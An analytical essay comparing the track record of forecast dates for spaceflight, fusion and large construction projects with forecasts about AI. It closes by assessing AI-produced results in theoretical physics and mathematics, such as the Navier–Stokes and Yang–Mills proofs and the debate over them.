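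All of these plans rely on Starship, the largest rocket ever built, which SpaceX wants to make fully reusable. On 28 September 2019, Musk said he wanted to try to reach orbit in less than six months. Starship first reached orbit seven years later, on 28 September 2026. One of the ship's six engines failed on the way up, and mission managers cut the planned ten-hour flight to about three hours, according to WFIT's *SpaceX's Starship launches on first orbital mission from Texas* (2026). On the next flight, in November, the ship reached orbit again, but the booster fell into the Gulf of Mexico and exploded, as WSVN's *SpaceX's Starship soars into orbit after booster explosion* reports.

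Starship's record, like Kurzweil's, depends on who grades it. Engadget's *How many SpaceX Starship rocket tests have failed?* (2026) counts from four to eleven failures in the first 14 launches. Jones (2026), in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*, notes that SpaceX has yet to pump propellant from one ship to another in orbit. Starship uses nearly all its fuel getting to orbit, so it can't go to the Moon or Mars without refueling there.

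### Going back to the Moon

Nobody has walked on the Moon since December 1972. These are the main dates that American leaders and NASA have given for a return since 2004:

| Announced | People land on the Moon |
|---|---|
| January 2004 | 2015–2020 |
| Before March 2019 | 2028 |
| March 2019 | 2024 |
| November 2021 | 2025 at the earliest |
| January 2024 | September 2026 |
| December 2024 | Mid-2027 |
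| October 2026 | 2028 |

In March 2019 the White House moved NASA's target for landing astronauts on the Moon from 2028 to 2024. The programme, called Artemis, has since slipped back to 2028. A landing that year would be four years later than the White House's target but would match NASA's earlier one.

Under NASA's (2026) update of 23 October, Artemis III, previously planned as the landing, will be a rehearsal in 2027 in which astronauts dock with test versions of two landers in Earth orbit. Artemis IV is to land in 2028. SpaceX and its rival Blue Origin are each building a lander, and NASA will choose between them as late as it can, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*. Having two landers gives some protection against delays at one company. But Sauers (2026), in *Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028*, reports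 that the rehearsal was already about three months behind schedule in September, and that NASA's administrator called summer 2027 the "best-case scenario".

Artemis has had far less money than Apollo. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) puts Apollo's cost up to the first landing at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars, and projects roughly $105 billion for Artemis, counting from 2017. That is about $35 billion a year for Apollo and $10 billion for Artemis.

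Even so, the schedule is behaving better than fusion's. Between March 2019 and October 2026, the date moved back four years while about seven and a half years passed, so each year of work brought the landing roughly half a year closer. At that rate, the two years or so left on the schedule would take more than four, and astronauts would land in 2031. China aims to land its own by 2030. (As with SPARC, this is a crude extrapolation, and one good year would change it.)

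### The Shuttle and the price of reaching orbit

The Space Task Group also wanted a reusable shuttle that would fly to orbit "in an airline-type mode". This was the only large part of its plan that the government funded, so it is a fairer test of the forecasters' judgement than Mars. The panel thought a shuttle could be available in 1977. An economic study for NASA in the early 1970s assumed just over 500 flights between 1979 and 1990, and NASA expected each to cost $10.5 million in 1971 dollars.

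| | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| First flight to orbit | 1977 | April 1981 |
| Flights by the end of 1990 | Just over 500 | 38 |
| Flights per year | About 43 on average | Nine in the busiest year, 1985 |
| Cost per flight, in 2010 dollars | About $56 million | About $450 million, or $1.5 billion with development and all other costs |

NASA's forecast left out development costs, so it is fairer to compare it with the $450 million figure, which is eight times as high. The first flight was four years late, which is fairly good for a new kind of vehicle.

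The cost forecasts were wrong partly because the flight rate forecasts were wrong. Suppose staff and facilities cost $3 billion a year no matter how often the Shuttle flies, and each flight adds $50 million. Each flight then costs about $120 million at 43 flights a year, but over $700 million at four and a half a year, the Shuttle's average over 30 years.

### Forecasts that were too pessimistic

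In January 1956, Richard Woolley, the new Astronomer Royal and Britain's most senior astronomer, told reporters that space travel was "utter bilge". The American government had announced a satellite programme the summer before, and the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, 21 months after his remark. Woolley's reasoning was mostly about money. He doubted that anyone would ever pay for space travel, and thought that astronomers would learn more if governments spent the same sum on telescopes. He may have been right about the telescopes, but he badly misjudged how much governments would be willing to spend on space.

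Many people in the launch industry were similarly sceptical when SpaceX set out to land and reuse its Falcon 9 boosters. In 2013, an executive at Arianespace, then the leading commercial launch company, said SpaceX was selling a dream. SpaceX landed a booster in December 2015 and reflew one in March 2017. Even in 2020, the head of a rival American company estimated that boosters would need to average about ten flights each before reuse paid off consistently. One booster has since made 36 return flights, according to Vesti.bg's *„Те нямат семейства*, though that is a record, not an average. In 2025, SpaceX made over half of the world's orbital launches.

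The doubters had decent evidence, since the only large reusable spacecraft they could judge by, the Shuttle, had cost more to fly than the throwaway rockets it was meant to replace.

Reuse has done less for launch prices than people often assume. These figures are for a full load to low Earth orbit, each in the dollars of its time:

| Vehicle | Dollars per kilogram | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
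| Space Shuttle | About 54,500 | Total programme cost |
| Falcon 9 in 2013, new booster every time | About 4,300 | List price |
| Falcon 9 in 2024, reused booster | About 4,000 | List price |
| Falcon 9 in 2020, reused booster | About 1,800 | SpaceX's own cost, from an executive's estimate |

Most of the fall in launch prices came before SpaceX had landed a rocket, and resulted from building an ordinary rocket cheaply. The list price per kilogram dropped by only about 30% after inflation between 2013 and 2024. SpaceX's own costs seem to have fallen much further, but it had little competition and so didn't need to pass the savings on. Someone who forecast in 2013 that reuse would more than halve the cost of a launch was probably right about SpaceX's own costs, but not about the prices its customers paid.

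### First flights and routine flights

In two of these projects, forecasters gave one date for a first demonstration and another for routine use, and the second kind of date did far worse:

| Project | First demonstration | Routine use |
|---|---|---|
| People on the Moon | Promised by the end of 1969, done in July 1969 | Surface base possible in the late 1970s, still not built |
| Space Shuttle | Promised for 1977, done in 1981 | Some 43 flights a year, never more than nine |

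Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list, of which about 45% came true, also includes space forecasts that were only partly met by the end of 2000. One item combined permanent crewed satellites, permanent lunar installations and travel between planets. The International Space Station received its first long-term crew in November 2000, eight weeks before the deadline, but the rest of the item still hasn't happened. Another item was artificial moons that would light large areas at night. In 1993, Russian cosmonauts unfurled a 20-metre mirror that swept a patch of light about five kilometres wide across Europe. The demonstration succeeded, but no town relied on such a mirror for light by 2000.

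Mars is an exception to the pattern. A crewed landing there would be a first demonstration, but the forecasts for it have slipped by 40 years or more. The obvious difference is that no government ever funded one. Of the first demonstrations that did get funding, the Moon landing was on time, the Shuttle was four years late and Starship reached orbit about six and a half years late.

Booster reuse is an exception, because it became routine within a few years of the first success. Musk still missed his own date. He promised that the same booster would fly twice within 24 hours in 2019, but by 2025 the quickest turnaround was about nine days. The Shuttle never had 43 payloads a year to carry, whereas SpaceX created its own demand for launches with Starlink, its internet satellite network, which has about 9,800 active satellites according to Engadget.

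These cases are few and all famous, so they support only a rough rule. A funded first demonstration tends to happen within several years of its promised date, while routine use may take decades longer or never come, unless a customer is already waiting. By that rule, it would not be surprising if the 2028 Moon landing slipped into the early 2030s. NASA also wants a Moon base in the 2030s, and Musk, according to Vesti.bg, expects a city on the Moon within ten years and self-sustaining cities on Mars between 2045 and 2055. Those are dates for routine use, and the Mars dates deserve almost no weight because nobody has landed there yet.

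## Why confident dates fail, and whether the reasons apply to AI

Fusion plants and Mars missions were late for several reasons, only some of which would also affect a forecast about AI. Researchers have measured a few of these reasons carefully, but we have to judge the rest from examples.

### Planners misjudge their own work

People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, even when they know that similar tasks took longer than they expected. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) tested it by asking 37 psychology students at a Canadian university to predict when they would submit their honours theses. Each student gave a best guess, a date if everything went as well as it possibly could, and a date if everything went as badly as it possibly could.

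| Type of guess | Average wait predicted | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Best guess | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, and about half of them missed even their worst-case date. The average leaves out four students who still hadn't submitted two semesters later. The guesses were still informative, because students who predicted longer times generally took longer.

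In a later experiment, students predicted when they would finish a short computer assignment. Almost all of them thought about their plans for the task, and fewer than one in ten mentioned how earlier assignments had gone. Reminding them of their past record made little difference. The optimism disappeared only when students also had to work out how that record applied to the new assignment. Of those students, 60% finished by the time they had predicted, compared with 29% of students who got no such instructions. But their predictions were no more accurate, because the average error was about as large as before and now went in both directions.

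The planning fallacy applies to people's predictions about their own work. In a study by Buehler and colleagues, students predicted on average that their work would take 5.5 days, and it took 6.8. Other students, asked to predict when someone else would finish, guessed 8.5 days on average. The planning fallacy is therefore a good reason to doubt Musk's dates for Starship or Helion's for its power plant, but a weaker objection to a survey panel or to outsiders who forecast what AI companies will do. Working in a company probably doesn't reduce the bias, since *Is your time always running out?* (Jarrett, 2005) reports that business students were even more optimistic in groups than alone.

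### Large projects run late, but some kinds much more than others

A thesis is a long way from a power station. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2019), in *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project*, written for a Canadian inquiry into a dam, compared how far different energy projects overran. They counted from the decision to build to the start of operation, and removed inflation from the costs:

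| Type of project | Number | Average cost overrun | Average schedule overrun | Share that ran late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 191 | 122% | 65% | 93% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 274 | 96% | 42% | 80% |
| Coal, gas and oil plants | 124 | 31% | 36% | 76% |
| Wind power | 53 | 13% | 22% | 64% |
| Transmission lines | 50 | 8% | 8% | 12% |
| Solar power | 39 | 1% | 0% | 22% |

A later study at Boston University covered 662 energy projects in 83 countries, according to Balkan Green Energy News. CleanTechnica's *Investment Risk for Energy Infrastructure Construction Is Highest for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) reports that the average project in the study cost 40% more than planned and finished almost two years late. Nuclear plants again went furthest over budget, by 102.5%, and solar had the lowest risk.

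A date for cheap energy from solar panels and a date for cheap energy from fusion should be judged differently, even if the same person gives both. Flyvbjerg and Budzier conclude that projects go best when they are quick to build and modular, meaning that builders repeat one small unit many times. Solar farms are the obvious example. Computing projects aren't automatically low-risk. The Lowy Institute's *Why big projects fail*, which reviews a book that Flyvbjerg co-wrote, lists IT projects with nuclear plants and Olympic Games among those most prone to extreme cost overruns.

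Helion's 2023 agreement with Microsoft allowed about five and a half years, to the end of 2028, for its fusion plant to come online. With the average nuclear overrun, the plant would come online in 2032. According to *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019), a fifth of nuclear projects took more than twice as long as planned. A delay that long would push Helion's plant past the middle of 2034. This comparison may be too favorable to Helion, because the builders of those nuclear plants already knew that fission could make electricity.

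Flyvbjerg and Budzier argue that such overruns come from optimism and deliberate underestimates, because honest error can't explain them. If the errors were honest, about as many dams should finish early as late, and planners should get better with practice. But four in five dams were late, and the average overrun hasn't improved in 60 years.

But a planner could be perfectly honest and still be late most of the time, simply by reporting the most likely duration. A seven-year project can finish ten years late but can't finish ten years early, so the possible durations have a long tail on the late side. Suppose they follow a lognormal distribution, a standard model for quantities with such a tail, and that σ measures its spread. Then

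$$\frac{\text{median}}{\text{most likely}} = e^{\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{\text{average}}{\text{most likely}} = e^{1.5\sigma^2}, \qquad P(\text{late}) = \Phi(\sigma)$$

where Φ(σ) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below σ. The median dam took 27% longer than planned, which makes σ about 0.49. The formulas then give an average overrun of 43%, almost exactly the real figure of 42%, and they make 69% of dams late. The real share was 80%. So much of the lateness could come from planners who reported their most likely date, but not all of it, and optimism or dishonesty may account for the rest. Kokotajlo's 2027 was a most likely year of this kind.

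### Steps that nobody listed

In 2004, the electricity company Ontario Power Generation approved a 10.2-kilometre water tunnel at Niagara, to open in autumn 2009. Its planners added 36 weeks to the schedule for the tunnelling contract to be 90% certain of meeting it. The tunnel opened in March 2013, 42 months late. The company said this was partly because workers had to restore the tunnel to a circular shape, a task missing from the original schedule.

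Boring the tunnel, which was on the planners' list, probably caused more of the delay than the task they left out. The machine advanced 6.06 metres a day instead of the expected 14.55. At those speeds, the whole tunnel would take 1,683 days rather than 701. That difference accounts for about 32 of the 42 months of delay and leaves ten for everything else, including the missing task.

Missing steps may matter more when nobody has done anything similar before. In 1962, for example, von Braun couldn't have planned for damage to astronauts' eyesight. Few forecasters publish the steps behind their dates, so it is hard to measure how often they miss one. A missed step can only make a date too early, though forecasters can also overlook shortcuts, which makes their dates too late.

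### Conditions, incentives and selective memory

People also introduce errors when they announce or repeat a forecast. They kept repeating the American fusion date of 1998 after the budget it depended on was gone, and they dropped Hassabis's qualifier "done right" within a day. In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that in about 50 years a computer would be able to pass for human at least 30% of the time in a five-minute conversation. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, an anonymous list of 29 failures, includes this prediction along with Turing's condition about memory capacity. That condition doesn't excuse the failure, because ordinary computers had the storage he specified, about a billion bits, well before 2000.

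Errors also come from people who gain from predicting an early date. Flyvbjerg and Budzier point out that politicians have often left office before anyone can check their promises, that lobbyists can push for projects other people will pay for, and that contractors risk only small penalties for overly optimistic bids. A company head who raises money by promising results in ten years is in a similar position.

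There is some evidence that published predictions about AI lean towards early dates. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares public predictions of human-level AI with seven surveys and sets of interviews involving similar people. The median dates from the surveys and interviews were later in three cases, by 7, 11 and 23 years, and two years earlier in one. In the other three, the answers fell within the range of the public statements. AI Impacts estimates the gap at about a decade. The gap could arise because people exaggerate in public, or because people with exciting opinions are more likely to publish them, even if everyone is sincere. Incentives can also favour late dates. The Arianespace executive who dismissed reusable rockets as a dream worked for a company that sold expendable ones.

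The record of dated predictions looks worse than it is because people remember spectacular failures better than predictions that came true on time. Keenable's list includes only predictions that failed, so its failure rate is 100% by design. There is also little evidence that early AI researchers all expected success soon. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* has only six public predictions from before 1980 in its data, all of them optimistic, while the 63 people who answered Michie's 1972 survey expected progress to take much longer.

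### What people predicted about AI before 2012

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of old AI forecasts. It used 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range.

Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away. They concluded that the two groups were indistinguishable and that expertise apparently added nothing.

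They also tested the Maes–Garreau law, a half-serious claim that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. The law did no better after AI Impacts removed duplicates and other doubtful entries, cutting the 95 predictions to 65. It also implies that older people would predict shorter waits, but the correlation between age and predicted wait was practically zero (−0.017).

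The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" or on something else, such as a model, but not whether the person making it was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently treated the 62 entries labelled "expert authority" as a list of experts, so several people, including Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the error and noted that Grace could find it only because the data were public. By then Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) had repeated the result in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*.

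Armstrong then sorted the predictions by what each person actually did:

| Group | Predicted a wait of 10–25 years | Predicted more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups do differ, then, though some are very small. There is still a preference for dates about two decades away, but it is weaker. An honest forecaster could say "20 years" every year for decades. If AI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving in any year, the median wait is always 20 years, however long people have already waited. Many people nonetheless find the preference suspicious, because 20 years is soon enough to be exciting and far enough away that nobody will check.

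Armstrong and Sotala also noticed that the 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like all the others, and inferred that newer ones probably had the same faults. AI Impacts objects that short-range predictions are more likely to have passed their deadlines, and so to have failed. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted AI in 10 years, one in 20 and one in 30. By 2011, six of the nine predictions would have failed, and three of those six would be 10-year predictions. The failed predictions would have a shorter range on average than the full set, even though people's forecasting habits never changed. So if the failures look just like the full set, those habits have probably changed, which makes older failures a poor guide to newer predictions.

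The 2012 study makes a more lasting criticism of the many predictions that AI would arrive once computers matched some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second. Armstrong and Sotala argue that these work only if AI requires no new ideas. They distinguish grind, which takes money and hard work and is fairly predictable, from insight, which isn't. Mathematicians, for example, rarely predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous nineteenth-century problem. The criticism is sound, but extra computing power and data have since improved language models so much that grind has clearly achieved more than many sceptics expected.

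### The argument from past failures

Sceptics about today's dates usually have an argument like this in mind:

Most predicted dates for transformative technologies have been too early. New physics and cheap energy from AI belong to the same class, so today's dates for them are probably too early as well.

The argument is reasonable, and nobody needs to understand fusion or quantum gravity to use it. Flyvbjerg and Budzier recommend a similar method for construction, which they call reference class forecasting. A planner collects at least 20 or 30 similar past projects, finds out how far they overran, and adjusts the new estimate to match. They also warn that planners who consider their own project unique tend to ignore other people's experience. But both of the argument's premises need qualification.

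### Forecasts that were too late

People who dispute the claim that past dates were too early often cite Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus. On 11 September 1933, he told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Fermi's reactor first ran a little over nine years later.

Rutherford's remark was more sensible than it sounds. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) quotes the report in *The Times*, in which he said that physicists could not expect to obtain energy "in this way". He was discussing a new machine that fired protons at atoms. Most of the protons missed, so the machine used far more energy than it released, and he was right that this would never make a power station. He didn't mention the possibility of using neutrons instead. Neutrons have no electric charge, so a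 nucleus doesn't repel them, and a nucleus that splits can release more neutrons to split others. The physicist Leo Szilard, who said Rutherford's dismissal had annoyed him, thought of such a chain reaction in London that autumn.

Rutherford's qualification soon disappeared too. On 13 September 1933, *Splitting the Atom*, in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, reported that experiments had proved hopes of atomic energy to be moonshine. His remark also may not have been a sincere forecast. The historian John Jenkin, quoted by Backreaction, thinks Rutherford played down atomic energy because he feared a new weapon. *Atomic Anatomy*, in Science News, also says he worried that people might release this energy before they had learned to live in peace.

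Recent forecasts of AI test scores are better evidence, because the forecasters gave numbers. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict several scores. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils.

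| Forecast made | Event | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| 2021 | Best score on MMLU, a test of general and professional knowledge, by June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| 2022 | AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | AI reached gold standard in July 2025 |

Steinhardt's forecasters had expected in 2021 that the MATH score would reach 52% in 2025, so AI made nearly four years of expected progress in less than one. But they overestimated how quickly AI would get better at resisting images designed to fool it.

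So the premise holds for fusion and Mars, but not for much of what AI has done recently. Old forecasts about computing also did better than other technology forecasts. But test scores are inputs to new physics and cheap energy, and a forecaster who is too pessimistic about a test can still be too optimistic about what follows from it.

### Whether AI belongs with the late technologies

People who expect early dates usually reply that the comparison with earlier technologies doesn't hold because AI speeds up research itself. A better AI model might help engineers design its successor something like ten times faster, which a better rocket didn't do for the next rocket. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, which is some evidence for this, at least within one company.

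The counter-argument is that someone still has to build the machine, test it and get a licence for it. If research takes *R* years, everything else takes *B* years, and AI speeds up only the research by a factor *s*, the total is

$$T = \frac{R}{s} + B$$

Suppose a hypothetical 20-year programme consists of eight years of research and twelve years of other work. Doubling the speed of research would save four years. Making it ten times faster would cut the total to 12.8 years, and even instant research would still leave twelve. AI might shorten the other work too, for instance by finding designs that need fewer prototypes. But no amount of analysis in 2004 would have changed the rock under Niagara, though better test drilling might have warned the planners.

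The reply about faster research is also weak because Altman's and Hassabis's dates already include the acceleration. They expect new physics and cheap energy soon because they expect AI to speed up science. The expected speedup can explain why their dates are earlier than those of most physicists, but it isn't also a reason to expect the events even sooner.

AI forecasts therefore fall into more than one class. When an AI system will be able to do theoretical physics is mainly a question about computing, where advances have often come sooner than recent forecasts predicted. A profitable fusion plant depends mainly on construction, so the nuclear record is a sensible place to start when estimating its date. New physics is harder to classify because the calculations are a computing problem, but an experiment may need a machine that takes decades to build.

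### Where a later date is the better guess

The evidence supports being less confident in any single year, whatever the event. It supports expecting delays mainly for the first plant of a new type, for routine use of something that has worked once, and for low prices that depend on either. That expectation should be strongest when the forecaster is building the machine and needs money for it. There is no good reason to add years automatically to a forecast of a test score or of what an AI system will be able to do on a computer.

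Even when predicting a later date is justified, it is easy to add too much time. The outsiders in the Waterloo experiment added so much that they were wrong by more days, on average, than the optimists they were correcting, although the difference was small enough to be chance. Someone who hears that a fusion plant will open in 2032 could automatically move the date to 2040 and be no more accurate. It would be better to keep some probability on 2032 and divide the rest between many later years and the possibility that the plant never opens.

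## New physics from AI: what would count and what limits the speed

Physicists describe almost everything they have measured with two theories. The Standard Model covers the known particles and three forces: electromagnetism, the strong force that binds atomic nuclei, and the weak force behind some kinds of radioactivity. General relativity describes gravity as the bending of space and time by matter and energy. No experiment has seriously challenged the Standard Model in half a century, according to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026). But the model has no particle to account for dark matter, the unseen mass that astronomers infer from the motion of galaxies.

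The two theories conflict. The Standard Model is a quantum theory, so it gives probabilities for what particles will do, while general relativity gives space and time one definite shape. The conflict rarely matters in practice, because gravity between two particles is too weak to measure and a planet is too large for quantum effects to show. But at the centre of a black hole, or just after the Big Bang, both theories should apply at once and they contradict each other, as Business Today's *Can AI solve physics' biggest mystery quantum gravity?* explains. When theorists treat gravity with the methods that work for the other forces, they get infinite answers. A quantum theory of gravity would remove the contradiction. Physicists have proposed several, including string theory and loop quantum gravity, but no experiment has confirmed any of them.

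### Four kinds of result

People use "new physics" for achievements of very different sizes. It helps to sort them into four levels:

| Level | What someone has done | Example from before AI | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved calculation | Worked out what an accepted theory predicts in a hard case | A short formula for gluon scattering, 1986 | Other theorists redo the calculation |
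| Proved foundation | Shown whether an accepted theory's equations make mathematical sense | Jean Leray's work on fluid equations, 1934 | Mathematicians or a proof-checking program |
| Proposed theory | Written down new laws of nature | The Higgs field, 1964 | Only a measurement |
| Confirmed theory | Observed an effect that the new laws predict and the old ones don't | The Higgs boson, 2012 | Independent experiments agree |

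Only a confirmed theory changes established physics. The other three milestones are inputs to such a theory, and it doesn't need all of them. Physicists confirmed the Standard Model without proving that its equations are mathematically sound. Conversely, a mathematically perfect theory may not describe our universe, as a theoretical physicist argues in Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026).

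### Solved calculations

AI's clearest successes have been in calculation. The gluon result of February 2026 concerns an amplitude, the quantity physicists use to compute the probability that particles will scatter in a given way. Each gluon has one of two spin orientations, negative or positive. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), when one gluon is negative and all the others are positive, the amplitude in the simplest approximation is nonzero for one precisely defined alignment of the gluons' momenta. The textbook argument that this amplitude is zero assumes that the momenta have no special alignment.

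The physicists worked out the cases with up to six gluons by hand. Their expressions were very long, because the number of terms grows faster than exponentially with the number of gluons. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, spotted a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. An unreleased version of OpenAI's model then took about 12 hours to produce the same formula with a proof. The physicists checked that the formula satisfies a standard recursion, which builds large amplitudes from small ones, and a known rule for particles with almost no energy. They spent a week breaking down the solution, checking it by hand and writing it up, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026).

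Alex Lupsasca, one of the physicists, calls this the first significant discovery in theoretical physics made by an AI. He works for OpenAI, but *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), from its rival Anthropic, also described the result as genuinely new and questioned only how far the method would generalise. The formula follows from the existing theory of gluons, so it does not change the laws of physics.

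A single success could be due to luck or a well-chosen problem. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on 50 unpublished problems from across theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, but a physicist from a neighbouring specialty would need much longer. Each answer was a number, or a string of numbers, that nobody could guess. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, solved 49 of the 50 when it could search the web and 46 when it couldn't, for an average of under $3 per problem. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46 with or without web access. The best open-weight model, one that anyone can download, solved 27 with web access.

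According to Understanding AI, Astra initially scored nearly 90%. When the researchers showed it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, Astra replied that the mistakes were in the human solutions, and the experts checked and agreed. Rechecking an answer key only where a model's answer differs can only raise the model's score, but the effect here is probably small, because Astra and an expert would rarely arrive at the same wrong number by chance. The researchers ran each agent once, so a repeat might give a slightly different score. Some contributors had also used AI to solve their own problems, so a few answers could have leaked.

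The problems were hard, but Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist applies known techniques to a new case. They had advised contributors to publish any important results instead of submitting them to the test. The test also graded only final answers, so a faulty derivation could pass if it ended in the right number. Another benchmark, *PHYRD* (2026), includes 43 problems that change the theoretical conditions of published work. Models' remaining failures there involved theoretical structure and missing arguments as well as algebra.

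Chandra and colleagues, who are mostly physicists, write that AI agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own. In their experience, agents are poor at swapping a hopeless problem for an easier one that is just as interesting, and the new problems they suggest tend to be dull. Chandra and colleagues admit they can't quantify this.

### Proved foundations

Physicists trust an equation when its predictions match experiments, but mathematicians also want to know that it never breaks down. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* describes how this difference led to a prize problem. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven unsolved problems. Two of them concern equations that physicists use every day, and OpenAI announced results on both in the autumn of 2026.

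Both results rely on Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof written as computer code. This helps because, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out, no researcher can personally verify everything they rely on. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement someone typed in, but people still have to decide whether that is the statement they wanted to prove.

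The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, a smooth external force acts on it, and a shrinking vortex spins ever faster while its total energy stays finite. This establishes C and D, two of the four statements that the Clay Mathematics Institute would accept as an answer. Both allow an external force, so the proof leaves open whether a smooth flow can break down without one.

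People at OpenAI chose the problem, gave groups of AI agents different versions of it, and passed useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and took 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it. OpenAI published the proof and its Lean translation and said it did not intend to claim the prize. Chandra and colleagues describe the problem as solved, but Троицкий вариант — Наука wrote in November that six of the seven prize problems still counted as unsolved.

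Real water never reaches infinite speed, because it consists of molecules and the equations treat it as continuous. The proof shows that the equations can fail as a description of an idealised fluid. It doesn't reveal a new effect in real ones. (Physicists already knew about molecules.)

The second problem, which is closer to fundamental physics, concerns Yang–Mills theory, the source of the equations behind the three forces of the Standard Model. Douglas (2004) explains in *Report on the Status of the Yang-Mills Millenium Prize Problem* that the prize requires a proof that the quantum version of the theory exists in four dimensions and has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. As late as March 2026, the proof of concept that Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) presented in *Formalization of QFT* was a Lean proof for a much simpler theory, in which the particles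 never interact.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof of the existence part, along with proofs for quantum chromodynamics (the theory of quarks and gluons) and for "a unified completion of the Standard Model". It gave the material to a committee of five physicists led by the Nobel laureate David Gross. On 10 November, the committee said it was satisfied with the existence proof for pure Yang–Mills theory, which contains no quarks. Its members had checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, matched the problem. They had not followed the whole argument, and wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version in ordinary language.

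Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI proved something weaker than the prize requires. To construct the theory, mathematicians define it on a grid of points and then shrink the spacing. A full proof would show that the results settle down to one well-understood limit. A compactness argument shows less. Take the sequence

$$1, -1, 1, -1, 1, -1, \ldots$$

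If the terms of a sequence stay within a fixed range, compactness guarantees that some selection of them converges to a limit. That limit may not be unique, since the odd terms could converge to 1 and the even terms to −1, and it may not have the desired properties. The official description of the Yang-Mills problem excludes existence proofs of this kind unless the solver also establishes properties of the limit, such as a mass gap. OpenAI's proof doesn't show that the limit is unique or that a mass gap exists, as Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* also reports.

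The official wording seems to support Woit, but Arthur Jaffe, who wrote it with Edward Witten, sat on the committee that approved the result. Whoever is right about the prize, the disagreement is mainly about how to describe the theorem.

OpenAI's other two claims are weaker. In late November the committee released the long manuscript, and Woit reports in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that its assessments of the quark and unified theories were "highly incomplete". He adds that the unified theory has no Higgs field. In the Standard Model that field gives other particles their mass, so a theory without it can't complete the Standard Model in any ordinary sense.

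Witten calls the Yang–Mills proof a "very important milestone" but says it probably won't change how physicists work. The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten thinks ten people like Balaban could have completed it by the 1990s. That makes it an example of what Armstrong and Sotala called grind. The mass gap has no such groundwork, and Witten guesses that a proof is "pretty far off".

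OpenAI also released 719 papers on 6 October, with solutions to at least 372 open problems in mathematics, according to Mint. udn's *AI Has Upended Math. Is Physics Next?* reports that in November a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. If the proof holds up, the standard example of a problem with no predictable solution date was solved within months of AI becoming good at mathematics. Such theorems don't belong on the scale, because they aren't about nature, but they suggest that mathematical difficulty alone won't hold AI back for long.

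### A proposed theory of quantum gravity

On 25 November 2026, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist affiliated with Stanford University who also works for OpenAI, posted the preprint *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*. It proposes a quantum theory of gravity in empty space (Chandrasekaran 2026).

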